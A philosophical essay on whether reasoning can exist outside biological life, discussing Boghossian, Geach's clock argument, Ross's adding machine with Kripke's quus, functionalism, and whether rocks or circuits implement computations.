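# Reasoning outside biological life: what kind of existence it has, and what words describe it

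## What it means to ask whether reasoning exists outside life

Whether reasoning can exist outside biological life is a question in the philosophy of mind, with roots in logic and metaphysics. To reason is to draw a conclusion from premises, evidence or aims because one takes them to support it, though philosophers dispute whether this "taking" is necessary. Every undisputed reasoner so far has been a living creature. Some philosophers think this is because reasoning needs a body, a metabolism or emotion. Others hold that no purely physical process reasons, in a brain or anywhere else. Functionalists hold that a machine with the right organisation would reason in the same sense as a person, whatever it was made of.

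A person believes that it rained last night and concludes that the streets are wet. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) uses this example to illustrate quick, effortless reasoning. Now suppose a small program stores the sentence "it rained last night" and the rule "if it rained last night, the streets are wet". The program compares the sentence with the first half of the rule and, since the two match, copies the second half into its store. In the person, nerve cells have fired and some connections between them have changed, while in the machine, voltages have risen and fallen and a few memory cells hold new values. One could in principle describe either episode from start to finish in these terms, without mentioning rain, streets, or one thing following from another.

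Suppose a person believes it is raining and concludes that the streets will be wet, and a machine runs a program that produces the same conclusion. A purely physical description of the person seems to leave out that the belief was about the rain and that the person came to expect wet streets because of it. It is much less clear that a physical description of the machine leaves out anything similar. Perhaps only the programmer takes the program to be about rain and streets, and philosophers disagree even about what makes a physical process a computation.

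### The act, the content and the capacity

The word "reasoning" can refer to what someone infers, to the act of inferring, or to the ability to infer, and these can exist separately. Boghossian defines an argument as a set of propositions, some serving as premises and one as the conclusion. An inference is a movement of thought. A card with the rain argument printed on it contains the argument, but no inferring takes place there. An inference can also be bad even when its conclusion follows from its premises. In Boghossian's example, Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic, but simply inferring it from them would be bad reasoning. A person in dreamless sleep isn't reasoning but still has the ability to, just as a swimmer on dry land can still swim.

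The question of whether reasoning exists outside life is mainly about the act of reasoning. A machine that prints a valid argument has produced the content of reasoning, but this leaves open whether the machine inferred anything. Mistakes do not settle the question either, since people who reason badly are still reasoning.

Hilary Kornblith, a philosopher who argues that animals reason, holds that a change of belief is an inference when representational states interact on the basis of their content. His example is the piping plover, a bird that feigns a broken wing to draw predators from its nest, but stops doing so for a particular animal that has proved harmless. Boghossian thinks this account is too broad. He imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, then thinks how much suffering there is in the world. The second thought depends on the content of the first,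 but the man has not inferred it. On Boghossian's account, a thinker who makes an inference must establish the premises as a reason for the conclusion, so that others can assess the reason as good or bad and hold the thinker responsible for reasoning well or badly, in a way that nobody is responsible for good or bad digestion.

Machines fail this last condition, Boghossian says, because people hold their designers, builders or users responsible instead. He acknowledges that he is stipulating a notion of inference, the one that matters for judging people's rationality, and that Kornblith's notion may well fit what people call inference in animals and machines. His exclusion of machines therefore follows from his definition rather than from a discovery about what goes on inside them. He wrote before today's language models, but their better performance alone would not change his verdict. A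 different view of responsibility might change it. Mark Richard, whom Boghossian is answering, holds that a person is responsible even for a conclusion produced by automatic mechanisms, because it is up to the person whether to keep it. Applying that view to machines would require knowing whether a machine can review a conclusion and drop it, and whether doing so is in any sense "up to it".

### Events, processes and states

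An event happens and is complete, a process goes on through time, and a state holds without anything having to happen. *The process of inference* finds all three in ordinary talk about the mind, and describes a tendency in late twentieth-century philosophy to explain mental states before events and processes. Philosophers who take this approach first say what a belief is, then identify inference with a certain process of revising beliefs. The order matters for machines because, if belief comes first, nobody can show that the rain program infers without showing that it believes something. A philosopher who starts with inferring does not have to show this at the outset.

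The usual tests for telling these categories apart are linguistic. In his 1957 paper "Verbs and Times", the philosopher Zeno Vendler sorted verbs into states, activities, accomplishments and achievements. One of his tests, as *Verbs, Times and Objects* explains, is whether a verb can answer the question "What are you doing?" "I am walking" works but "I am believing" does not, which marks believing as a state. Walking (an activity) and walking to the shops (an accomplishment) both pass this test, but they differ when interrupted. Someone who stops walking has still walked, but someone who stops walking to the shops may never have walked there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014) gives a further test using phrases of time: Sam swims *for* an hour but writes a letter *in* an hour. Achievements, such as reaching a summit, happen at an instant, even if the climb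 takes a long time.

Applied to verbs of reasoning, the tests give roughly these results.

| Verb phrase | "I am ...ing" | "for an hour" | "in an hour" | Vendler's class | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ponder the question | yes | yes | no | activity | process |
| work out the answer | yes | odd | yes | accomplishment | process with a set end; an event once complete |
| conclude that the streets are wet | odd | no | yes, meaning after an hour | achievement | event |
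| believe that the streets are wet | no | yes | no | state | state |

An argument, as well as intuitions about English, supports this placing of "conclude". In *Content and the Stream of Consciousness*, Soteriou asks what it would be to stop someone halfway through judging that something is so. If judging were an accomplishment, that person would have started to judge but not finished, and it is hard to say what half a judgement would be. He therefore treats judging as the instantaneous acquiring of a belief. Calculating whether something is so takes time and may end in a judgement. The resulting belief is a state, which needs no further activity to continue.

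A claim that machines reason could therefore be about something that goes on, something that happens or something that holds afterwards. The program's run includes all three: the comparing goes on, the copying happens, and the new entry is then in the store. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because a landslide has the same temporal parts. The slope gives way, the rocks slide, and they then lie in the valley. The tests are also hard to carry over from people to machines. *Verbs, Times and Objects* considers only temporal properties that a person can recognise by reflecting on her own experience, such as that reading a sentence took a few moments. This excludes the frequency of the electrical pulses in her brain. For a machine, at least at first, we have only measurements of that excluded kind. An engineer can time the comparing and the copying to the nanosecond without learning whether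 the program was pondering when it compared and concluding when it copied.

*An Ontology for Event Semantics* helps clarify what there could be "beyond" the physical changes. It proposes that processes constitute events without being identical to them. A process and the event it constitutes have the same parts in space and time, but the process could have occurred without the event. For instance, someone's steps into the road are part of crossing it only if she gets to the other side. If we extend this proposal to machines, so that circuit activity constitutes inference in a similar way, then we can say that a machine infers without adding a non-physical ingredient to the voltages. But we need a reason to think that these voltage changes, in this setting, amount to an inference.

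### Two readings of "ontological event"

"Ontological event" is not an established term in philosophy. Ontology is the study of what exists, and calling reasoning in a machine an ontological event could mean either of two things.

On the modest reading, an ontological event is a particular occurrence of reasoning, with a date, a place and perhaps a bearer (whatever does the reasoning). Evidence for it would concern that one episode. One could replace the stored sentence with "it did not rain last night", or with an irrelevant sentence about the price of bread, and see whether the conclusion still appears. A conclusion that appears regardless of the premise was not drawn from it. Passing this test is not enough, since the depressive's gloomy thought also depends on what he was thinking before. One would also want signs that the step follows the support the premise gives, for example that it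 generalises to new subjects and no longer occurs when the support is removed. A person who learns that the street has a roof gives up the conclusion, while the rain program, as described, keeps it.

The strong reading is that a new kind of thing has come to exist. No single episode could establish that, however well documented. It would require comparing the machine with what existed before, including pocket calculators, animals and people, and finding a feature that they lacked and that explains enough to justify a new category. Part of the disagreement would be about classification, and more measurements of the machine might not resolve that part.

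### Functionalism and multiple realisability

Whether the machine's reasoning could be of the same kind as a person's depends on what makes a mental state the kind of state it is. In the 1950s a number of philosophers identified kinds of mental state with kinds of brain state. The standard example was pain, which they identified with the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. Hilary Putnam argued against this view in a series of papers in the 1960s. If an octopus and a mammal can both be hungry, but the physical states that go with their hunger differ, then hunger is not identical with either physical state. One such case would be enough to refute the view, and Putnam thought it very likely that there were many. He also saw no reason to rule out in advance that robots or silicon-based creatures might share human mental states. The thesis that different physical processes can realise the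 same kind of mental state or event is called multiple realisability.

Putnam proposed functionalism in place of the theory he rejected. It defines a mental state by its causal role, meaning its causes and effects. The belief that it rained, for example, is whatever state wet windows and weather reports tend to produce and that, together with other states, leads a person to expect wet streets and look for boots. Putnam's model was the computer. A machine made of cogs and one made of electrical parts can have corresponding states, with the same causal relations and sequence among them. Alan Turing had made a similar point in 1950. He argued that because Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine was entirely mechanical, the use of electricity in both modern computers and nervous systems could not matter much to the theory.

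Reasoning looks like a good candidate for this treatment. Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computation, points out that a mousetrap can work by a spring or by glue but must take in a mouse, whereas a computer's inputs can themselves come in different physical forms. Premises seem to be like a computer's inputs, since they can arrive as speech, ink or voltages. But functionalism does not entail that any particular machine reasons. The rain program has no boots to look for and only stores a sentence about wet streets, so its state fills only a small part of the role that the belief has in a person.

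Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), object that philosophers have counted cases of multiple realisation too freely. A physical difference alone is not enough. A red corkscrew and a blue one are not two ways of realising a corkscrew, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. In a real case, two things must belong to the same psychological kind and differ in the features that make them members of it. The supposed examples may fail either condition. Hunger in an octopus and hunger in a person look alike under a loose description, such as "a state that makes the animal seek food", but the mechanisms may look alike under that description too. A closer description shows how the mechanisms differ, but it may also show differences between the hungers.

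The best reply goes back to Jerry Fodor, who argued in the 1970s that a science may group things by the generalisations they support. Shells, banknotes and signed cheques have little in common physically, but all of them can serve as money, and economics could not state its laws if it had to treat each separately. Likewise, if octopuses and people obey the same psychological generalisations, hunger is a single kind for psychology, even if it differs between them in finer detail. This reply seems right, though incomplete, and it makes the matter partly empirical, because somebody has to find the shared generalisations. A person and a calculator doing sums share some, at least about which answers follow which questions, but the person and the rain program share very few, as the example of the roofed street shows.

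Anyone who claims an ontological event in the strong sense faces a difficulty. The better the evidence that a machine does what people do when they infer, the more its inferring looks like an old kind of event in a new material. If its activity is of a different kind, something new may have appeared, but then one needs a reason to call it reasoning. The most promising response is to argue that a new kind of thing is doing a familiar kind of inferring.

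### What "reasoning needs X" can mean

Most arguments against reasoning outside life rest on the claim that reasoning needs something living reasoners have. "Needs" can mean quite different things here.

The claim that reasoning requires X may be about origins. Human reasoning arose in animals under pressure to survive, and without that history there would have been no human reasoners. The claim may also be about what helps people to reason, as sleep does, and pencil and paper. Or it may mean that X is part of what reasoning is, as having three sides is part of being a triangle, in which case X is a constitutive requirement.

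Suppose X is a living body, and consider a machine without one. If bodies only caused reasoning to arise in animals, something else, such as engineering, may have caused it in the machine. Ruling this out would require showing that nothing else could cause reasoning, and the history of animals does not show that. If bodies only help reasoning, the machine may reason less well or have a substitute for the help. If a living body is part of what reasoning is, the machine does not reason, but neither of the other claims implies this. The same holds for metabolism or emotion. The fact that all known reasoners have had X does not show which claim is true, because we would expect it under any of the three.

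The distinction between the claims is not always clear. A sunburn is by definition a burn caused by the sun, so an identical burn from a lamp is not a sunburn. Someone could say that an evolutionary history is likewise part of what reasoning is. That would be a constitutive claim about a cause, and it would need its own defence. A constitutive requirement also excludes only the things that fail to meet it, so if reasoning required a body but not a living one, a robot might qualify.

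Consciousness is one more candidate for X. A thing is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if there is something it is like to be that thing. This is different from moving between contents on the strength of the support between them, and each appears able to occur without the other. Someone can feel a toothache without inferring anything, and psychologists since Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century have spoken of unconscious inferences in vision. Boghossian does not count those as inferences in his sense, because they are not under the person's rational control, but even he allows that in quick everyday reasoning a person can tacitly take premises to support a conclusion. Some philosophers nevertheless think reasoning requires consciousness. They may define inferring as a conscious act, or hold that only a conscious being can reason, even if some of its inferences are unconscious.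 On either view, evidence that a machine lacked consciousness would also be evidence that it did not reason. Everyone else can investigate whether a machine reasons without first settling whether it is conscious.

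## Geach's argument that a thought cannot be timed by a clock

An engineer who has timed every step of a program may still not know when, or whether, it reached a conclusion. Peter Geach, an English logician and philosopher, found a similar difficulty in people and argued from it that thinking is not an activity of the body at all. He made the argument in "What Do We Think With?", an essay in his book *God and the Soul* (1969). *A Correction to Dillard's Reading of Geach's Temporality Argument for Non-Materialism* (2023) summarises it as follows.

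1. A clock can time basic bodily activity.
2. A clock cannot time basic thinking.
3. Therefore basic thinking is not bodily activity.

The argument is valid, since nothing can both have a feature and lack it. Premise 1 seems as true of circuits as it is of muscles and nerve cells, so if the argument works, neither the voltages in a machine nor anything that happens in a brain is thinking. Timing an activity, in the sense Geach needs, means matching it with other physical events that begin and end at roughly the same time, such as the sweep of a second hand.

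### The beetle and the pack of cards

Geach supports premise 2 by contrasting thoughts with sensations and images. A pain can be long or short, and it can come and go. The philosopher Norman Malcolm once remarked that a mental image could stay before the mind's eye for just as long as a beetle took to crawl across a table. Geach agreed, but in a passage from the book reprinted on the curiosities website Futility Closet (2021), he denies that this could be true of a thought, such as the thought that the pack of cards is on the table. He says it would be nonsense, not merely false, to say that he "was thinking" that thought for as long as the beetle crawled. Lewis Carroll's White Knight "was thinking of a plan", but for Geach this means only that the Knight had a number of thoughts one after another.

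English usage gives premise 2 little support, because people do say things like "I was thinking all the way home that I'd left the oven on." Geach could answer that such a person had the same thought repeatedly, kept picturing the oven, or was worried throughout. That may be right, but the answer relies on a theory of what a single thought is, and that theory would then have to support premise 2.

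Geach had given the theory in an earlier book, *Mental Acts* (1957), which Soteriou quotes at length. He argues that the words of a sentence come one after another, but the parts of a thought cannot. Someone who has got as far as "the pack of cards" has not yet thought part of the thought that the pack is on the table, because that thought occurs with its whole content or not at all. Geach was attacking the psychologist William James, who held that the thought lasts as long as the sentence and passes through phases in which different words are prominent, even, as Geach notes with some scorn, "the" and "of". Soteriou concludes more generally, and it seems correctly, that the parts of what someone thinks are not stages in the thinking of it.

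Geach's point about content rules out a succession of parts in a thought, but he needs a further argument to rule out duration. The notes of an organ chord all sound together, and the chord may still last four seconds. Colin McGinn, in *Thought and Time*, agrees that people do not assemble a thought piece by piece, as they assemble an utterance. Someone who has a conjunctive thought does not first think one half, then add "and", then think the other half. But McGinn also says that a thought may take time to form, much as the brain takes time to produce the visual field even though it produces all the parts together.

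### Neither a duration nor an instant

Geach denies that a thought has duration, but he also denies that it happens at an instant, the way a runner crosses a finishing line. If thoughts were instantaneous, it seems that either there would be gaps of thoughtlessness between them or any stretch of time would contain an unlimited number of them. Geach thinks we face this choice only if we picture time as a container that exists before any events do, so that every event must fill either a stretch of it or a point in it. He associates this picture with Newton and Kant. Without it, we can just describe how events are related in time, and thoughts may have some of these relations to physical events but not others. A series of thoughts can occur to someone during a particular half hour, but no stretch of physical events is even approximately simultaneous with any one thought in the series, so better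 instruments could not find one.

*On the Processuality of Thought*, a defence of Geach, describes a philosopher who realises over breakfast that one proposition follows from two others, and who eats quickly to write this down before losing track of it. The thought came that morning and affected what the philosopher did, but there was no precise moment when it came.

The example doesn't establish Geach's claim. There is no precise moment at which dough becomes bread either, and baking is a physical process. Geach has to show that a thought lacks even an approximate time, but the thought in his example seems to have one. It had not come when the philosopher sat down to breakfast, and it had come by the time the philosopher began to hurry. If someone at the table had asked every few seconds whether the proposition followed, the interval between the last "I don't know" and the first "yes" might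 have been quite short. Geach could reply that this dates the ability to answer and not the act of thinking. He would then have to explain how an act can happen during breakfast and make someone eat faster, yet not fall within any shorter period.

Soteriou leaves Geach's view of time aside. If judging is instantaneous, as he holds, premise 2 no longer separates thinking from the body, because bodies undergo instantaneous changes too. Examples include reaching a summit and crossing a border, which Steward (2018) mentions in *Occurrent States*. A climber's arrival at the summit takes no time, but nobody supposes that this makes it immaterial, and a clock can still record when it happens.

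### What Geach thought the argument proved

Geach concludes only that thinking is not one of the body's activities. He does not conclude that people think with an immaterial part of themselves, because that would follow only if a person had to think with some part or other, and he refuses to assume this. Stephen Theron's *A Correspondence with Peter Geach* (2025) prints Theron's 1981 essay about Geach with Geach's comments on it. In several of these comments, Geach objects that words such as "part" are too flexible to support an argument.

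Geach allowed that there could be thinkers without living bodies. In one comment, he tells Theron to reread the essay's defence of the possibility of separated souls, meaning souls that exist after death without a body. His reasons for believing that such souls actually exist were religious. He took the Church's way of praying as a guide to what to believe, and he held that the Christian hope was in any case the resurrection of the body. His argument about clocks therefore allows for thinking outside biological life but doesn't provide an example of it.

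### Dillard's objections

The philosopher Peter Dillard has attacked the argument more than once. In *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011) he concluded that it fails to show that thinking is immaterial. The 2023 correction replies that he misread "thoughts" as referring to states, such as beliefs, when Geach meant acts. The difference matters because a belief that lasts ten years is no objection to the claim that an act of thinking has no length. The correction leaves open whether the argument succeeds when read properly.

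Dillard (2024), in *Out of the Ordinary*, raises two further objections. One is that Geach never makes clear in what sense thinking is a "basic" activity, though his argument depends on it. Suppose a gunman shoots someone on Monday and the victim dies on Thursday. It is hard to say how long the killing took, or when it happened. Yet the gunman killed by pulling a trigger, and a clock could have timed that. An activity that is hard to time may therefore still be bodily, if people do it by doing something else that a clock can time. Geach needs thinking to be basic in the sense that people do not do it by doing anything else, or in some other sense that blocks this reply.

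Soteriou's account suggests one way thinking might not be basic. A person may make a judgement in the course of saying something silently to herself, and the silent sentence takes a second or two. Calling this event a judgement describes it by its result, a new belief, and leaves out its length, just as "casting the deciding vote" can describe someone's raising an arm without indicating how long the arm took to go up. If judgements are like this, Geach noticed a feature of how we describe certain events, and the events themselves may have durations. Soteriou leaves open whether every conscious judgement needs a vehicle such as a silent sentence, and Geach's premise could still hold for any that do not.

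Dillard's other objection starts from a view Geach took from Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman says "He's late again" and means Tom. Wittgenstein asked when, in such a case, the speaker meant the person, and the question seems to have no good answer. On a common reading of Wittgenstein, this is because no inner act of meaning accompanied the words. She meant Tom because of the surrounding circumstances, including what she would have said if asked. Geach accepted that there are no interior acts of meaning. Dillard argues that the same considerations rule out interior acts of thinking, which leaves nothing for premise 2 to be true of. This is an effective reply to Geach, but it also creates a problem for anyone who wants to locate reasoning in a brain or a machine. If there is no inner act of concluding, nobody can find one in either place, and the question becomes what the person or the machine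 can say and do.

### Single thoughts in a continuous stream

Geach also used the unity of thoughts to argue that there is no stream of thought, only a series of thoughts that one could count. The philosopher Elijah Chudnoff answers him in The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Phenomenology*. Chudnoff accepts that all the parts of a thought occur together and that successive thoughts have no parts in common, but he denies that this keeps thoughts out of the stream. On his account, experiences form a stream because a person experiences neighbouring ones as belonging together, and this does not require them to share parts. For example, the sight of a lemon and the taste that follows it have no parts in common. Thoughts could be separate items within a continuous flow of experience, just as the whole numbers are separate points on the continuous line of real numbers. To exclude thoughts from the stream,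 Geach would have to show that a thought is never unified in this way with the experiences around it, and Chudnoff sees no reason to believe that.

In the discussion below the post, a reader asked whether Geach would be right if the brain turned out to work in separate steps, as the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949. Chudnoff replied that the brain and the mind need not match in this respect. A continuous brain process could make up a series of separate thoughts, perhaps one each time it reached some threshold, and a series of separate brain events could make up a single enduring mental state. This shows that a difference in temporal pattern does not prove that two things are unconnected, or that one of them is immaterial. It does not refute Geach, who denies that thoughts have the time-relations that a series of separate thoughts would give them.

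### What happens when someone proves something

Soteriou's distinction between calculating and judging shows how a process can contain events that are not themselves processes. Steward adds that a person is running at a given instant only because that instant falls within a longer period of running, and that some pauses do not end a process. For example, someone who leaves the kitchen to answer the phone can truthfully say that she is making a cake, provided she still intends to finish it.

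Suppose a student proves that the sum of any two odd numbers is even. She starts at 10:00, takes a phone call in the middle, and finishes at 10:07.

| Stage | What goes on | What happens | What then holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | She looks for a way to write any two odd numbers | She realises that 2m + 1 and 2n + 1 will do, where m and n are whole numbers | She believes that the numbers have this form |
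| Adding | She adds them and rearranges the result | She sees that the sum is 2(m + n + 1) | She believes that the sum is twice a whole number |
| Phone call | She is still proving the theorem, though she has paused | Nothing that belongs to the proof | She keeps the beliefs she has acquired |
| Finishing | She considers what the last line shows | She concludes that the sum is even | She believes the theorem and can give a reason for it |

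She was proving the theorem throughout the seven minutes, but she had not proved it until the end. Her concluding was not a separate activity that followed the adding. She also need not have concluded that the sum was even at the moment she wrote "so the sum is even." She may have seen the result coming while she was still rearranging, or written the line out of habit and understood it a few seconds later.

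Steward's account of states suggests why the exact instant can be hard to find. She doubts that anyone could know that Beijing is the capital of China for only a single instant, because knowledge has to connect with a person's abilities and history, and she thinks something similar may be true of belief. If so, whether the student believed the theorem at a particular instant depends partly on what was true of her over a longer period around it. And if to conclude something is to acquire a belief, then no record of that instant alone, however detailed, could show that she had concluded anything. This explains much of what struck Geach about thoughts and clocks without making thinking immaterial.

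### Putting a time on a machine's conclusion

Suppose that a program proves the same theorem by rewriting formulas, and that its log records the time of each step to the nanosecond. The program derives the last formula, checks it, stores it, and makes it available to other proofs. To pick one of these steps as the moment of concluding, the engineer needs an account of what concluding is, which the log does not contain. If concluding means acquiring a belief, she would also have to look beyond the moment of storage, because a formula that the program erases before anything can use it is probably not a belief. Chudnoff's remark about thresholds may help, since concluding could consist in a continuous or stepwise process reaching a certain point, but someone would still have to say which point and why.

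The timings do not show whether the machine draws a conclusion at all, because a second program could store the finished proof as text and print it line by line with exactly the same delays.

Geach's argument does not show that the machine fails to reason, even if a clock can time everything it does. A clock can also time the firing of nerve cells, and Geach never doubted that people think. In his view, a person thinks even though none of the bodily events that a clock can time is the thinking. His argument does not rule out that the same is true of a machine, but it gives no reason to believe that it is.

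Soteriou suggests in a note that for a calculation to be something a person does, rather than something that happens in a part of her, she must do something that shows she grasps how her thoughts are structured. A series of changes from one mental state to another is not enough. The student might show this grasp by trying her method on three odd numbers and noticing that the sum is now odd. Comparable evidence about the program would have to concern what the whole system can do with the proof, so the exact time at which one of its circuits changed state would not count.

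## Ross's adding machine and whether a physical process can infer

The American philosopher James Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, reversed Geach's approach by looking for a feature that thinking has and physical activity lacks. He thought he found one in simple arithmetic. When a person adds two numbers, Ross argues, it is definite that she is adding, and not doing something else that happens to give the same answer. He claims that no physical process is definite in this way, so adding is not wholly physical, and a calculator, which is wholly physical, does not add. Ross says the same of valid inference and eventually of all thought, though he admits that the claim about all thought is harder to defend.

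Ross argues against the view that a thought is only a physical process. He allows that thinking involves the body, that thoughts may have a physical medium, such as speech, and that some may be impossible without feeling or sensation.

### What adding requires

According to Ross, someone who gets 22 from 11 and 11 is adding only if what she is doing would, mistakes aside, give the right sum for any other pair of numbers, such as 44 for 22 and 22. Most numbers are too long for anyone to say or remember, but this limits how much adding she can do without changing what she is doing. Someone who forgets to carry a digit is still adding, though badly, but someone who guesses the right answer is not. Ross also imagines a device that could give the same answers as addition without adding, because it goes to an address, collects the answer in a sealed envelope and hands it over unopened.

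The validity of an inference depends on this definiteness. The argument about the rain has the form "if p then q; p; therefore q", which logicians call modus ponens. No argument of that form leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever p and q are. A form that matched modus ponens for arguments about rain but failed for arguments about snow would not guarantee this. Ross concludes that a piece of valid reasoning must actually have a valid form, not just come close to one.

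### Plus and quus

To show that physical processes lack this definiteness, Ross borrows an example from Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke defines a function called "quus". If x and y are both below 57, x quus y is their sum. Otherwise it is 5. Imagine an adding machine whose users have only ever entered numbers below 57.

| Numbers entered | Plus gives | Quus gives | In the machine's record? |
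|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| 30 and 45 | 75 | 75 | yes |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 | yes |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 | no |

The machine's whole record fits both functions. In Kripke's own example, a person who has never added numbers this large answers "125", and a sceptic asks what fact about her shows that she used to mean plus by "+" and not quus. The suggestion is absurd, but the sceptic wants to know what makes it false. She might cite a general rule she learned as a child, but the sceptic can then ask what she meant by the words of the rule.

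One could test the machine by entering 68 and 57. If it prints 125, it does not compute quus, but it may still fit a similar function that departs from addition at some higher number. One of Ross's functions departs too late to test. It gives ordinary sums until long after the expected end of the universe, and one more than the sum from then on. The late departure only illustrates how this function differs from addition, because a machine that really computed it would have been computing it from the start, even while every answer was an ordinary sum.

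Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which function is being computed. Ross concludes instead that the machine computes none of them, because anything that adds must be adding and not doing something incompatible with adding. "The machine adds the way puppets walk," he writes. Ross attributes the sceptical conclusion to Kripke, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke endorsed neither the sceptic's argument nor the solution he offered to it.

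### What the wiring settles

An engineer can study a machine by opening it, as well as by checking a record of its past answers. Suppose she finds a circuit that adds numbers of up to eight binary digits (up to 255), working column by column and carrying, as children do on paper. Even if nobody ever enters a number above 56, the wiring and the laws of nature determine that 68 and 57 would produce 125. Ross says that rival functions can differ over what a thing would have done in other circumstances. Here, the physical facts determine what the machine would have done, and they rule out quus.

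The wiring settles less clearly which operation the machine performs when a sum is too large for it to hold. Given 200 and 100, the circuit cannot store the ninth binary digit of the sum and gives 44, which is 300 minus 256. The same circuit could be described as adding and running out of room, or as correctly performing a different operation, in which numbers start again from zero after 255, like hours on a clock.

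Mistakes raise a similar difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a woman who never carries when she adds, and so answers "28" to "19 + 19". If her dispositions to answer determine what she means by "+", 28 is the correct answer to the question as she understands it. A decimal machine with a missing carry wire would also give 28, and a description of its actual wiring would not include the fact that a wire was missing.

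The philosopher Simon Blackburn replies that a thing can be disposed to do something in conditions it can never be in. A glass is fragile enough to break on a planet near Alpha Centauri, though nobody can get it there. Perhaps a person is likewise disposed to give the sum of numbers too large for her to think about. Boghossian objects that the glass would not have to change in order to break there, whereas the person might need a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to be world champion.

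To extend the eight-digit circuit, someone would have to build more columns, which could continue addition or a rival function. David Lewis's answer to Kripke suggests a reason to prefer addition, which he held to be a more natural function than quus because adding goes on in the same way when the numbers get big. In the circuit, this sameness is partly physical, since each new column that continues addition would be a copy of the last. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another objection is that people know what they mean without comparing how natural the candidates are, but this has little force for a calculator, which need not know what it computes. Ross is right that a finite circuit does not logically entail one infinite function, but he has not shown that the circuit's structure gives no reason to prefer one.

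### Rocks that run programs

Hilary Putnam, who had proposed functionalism, later argued that it is too easy for a physical system to count as running a computation. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (1996), sets out the argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in the same total state twice. Its successive states during the seven minutes can be labelled s1 to s7. A simple abstract machine alternates between two states, A and B. If "A" stands for s1, s3, s5 or s7, and "B" stands for s2, s4 or s6, the rock goes through the same sequence as the machine, ABABABA. The same method works for longer programs. John Searle argued similarly that, under the right interpretation, his wall could be running WordStar, an early word processor. By these arguments, if running the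 right program were enough for reasoning, rocks and walls would reason.

Chalmers answers that a program specifies more than the sequence of states in one run, because it also specifies what would happen from states that never come up and with other inputs. A rock that implements the program would therefore reliably go into a condition that stands for B whenever it was in one that stands for A. Putnam's rock isn't guaranteed to do this, since a slight change in its surroundings might have sent it into some other condition.

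Chalmers shows that this requirement is too weak for machines without inputs, since anything containing a clock and a dial can satisfy it. He therefore also requires the system to have separate parts, each in its own region. What each part does next must depend on the others in the way the program specifies. To imitate this by Putnam's method, every part would have to keep a record of all the parts at every step. A system with only three parts would grow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger in a hundred steps. No rock grows like this, but the eight-digit circuit has the required parts and connections.

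Mark Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), replies with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period any open physical system goes through the sequence of states that a program goes through in one run. Chalmers would accept this but deny that it amounts to running the program. They disagree about whether what a system would have done in other circumstances can matter to what it is now. Chalmers acknowledges that requiring this raises a serious difficulty for consciousness, since cutting a wire that is idle during a run seems unlikely to change anyone's experience. The requirement is more plausible for inference, since whether someone drew a conclusion from a premise seems to depend partly on what she would have concluded without it.

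Chalmers's reply excludes the rocks but leaves some of the indeterminacy that concerns Ross. He allows that one system can implement several computations at once, and Oron Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation permit this even when the computations are complex and quite different. Suppose, for example, that a logic gate's output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes "and". If it stands for "false", the gate computes "or", because the output is then false only when both inputs are false. What the gate does and would do is the same either way.

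An engineer can accept both descriptions of the gate, but concluding "it rained and it snowed" is not the same as concluding "it rained or it snowed". Ross is therefore right that inferring needs something definite that the gate alone does not have. That something might still be physical, such as a connection to a sensor that produces a high voltage when it rains.

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation adds the requirement that a computing system have a purpose. It must be a mechanism whose function is to turn inputs into outputs by a rule that depends on differences between the inputs, not on the material that carries them. A rock has no such function, so it doesn't compute. The account also explains how a calculator can go wrong. If its function is to add, printing 28 for 19 + 19 is a malfunction.

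But a calculator has this function because of what it does for the people who make and use it. Ross could accept that and say the definiteness comes from their thoughts. Evolution might give animals functions that nobody intended, but no situation has arisen in which natural selection would favour addition over a rival function that gives different answers only for numbers no animal could reach.

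### Whether the argument rules out people too

People also have finite brains and give a finite number of answers in their lives. If being finite prevents a calculator from adding, it seems to prevent people from adding too. Ross accepts that it would if people were only physical, but since people do add, he concludes that they are not only physical.

Someone could respond that people only simulate addition too. Ross finds this unacceptable because it would mean that nobody has ever reasoned validly or proved a theorem. He also thinks the response is self-defeating, since we must have a definite idea of addition to claim that we fall short of it. Having that idea is already a case of definite thinking.

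This reply works against someone who denies that people add, but not against someone who thinks that people are physical and do add. They reject Ross's claim about physical processes, and our certainty that we add is no evidence about what adding is made of. Some philosophers hold that nobody can explain facts about meaning in other terms, but that the physical facts about a person and her surroundings still settle what she means. On this view, a physical being can definitely add even though no purely physical description of her includes that fact. Others side with Ross here. Boghossian argues that if meaning is determinate, non-semantic facts do not settle it, and Anandi Hattiangadi has argued that the physical facts do not settle what thoughts are about.

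Kripke's sceptic also causes trouble for Ross's own view, because the sceptic considers more than physical facts. A person may inspect her whole mind, including her experiences and mental images, and still find nothing that rules out quus. Kripke even considers a special, irreducible state of meaning addition, but complains that its nature would be completely mysterious. Ross needs something like this state, because an immaterial act of adding 11 and 11 still happens only once, and something has to make it apply to 68 and 57. Ross holds that the act simply has the form of addition. He may be right, but if a thought can have that form without further explanation, being immaterial does not explain why it does, and Ross needs another reason to deny that a physical creature's thought could have the same form.

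### When one state follows from another

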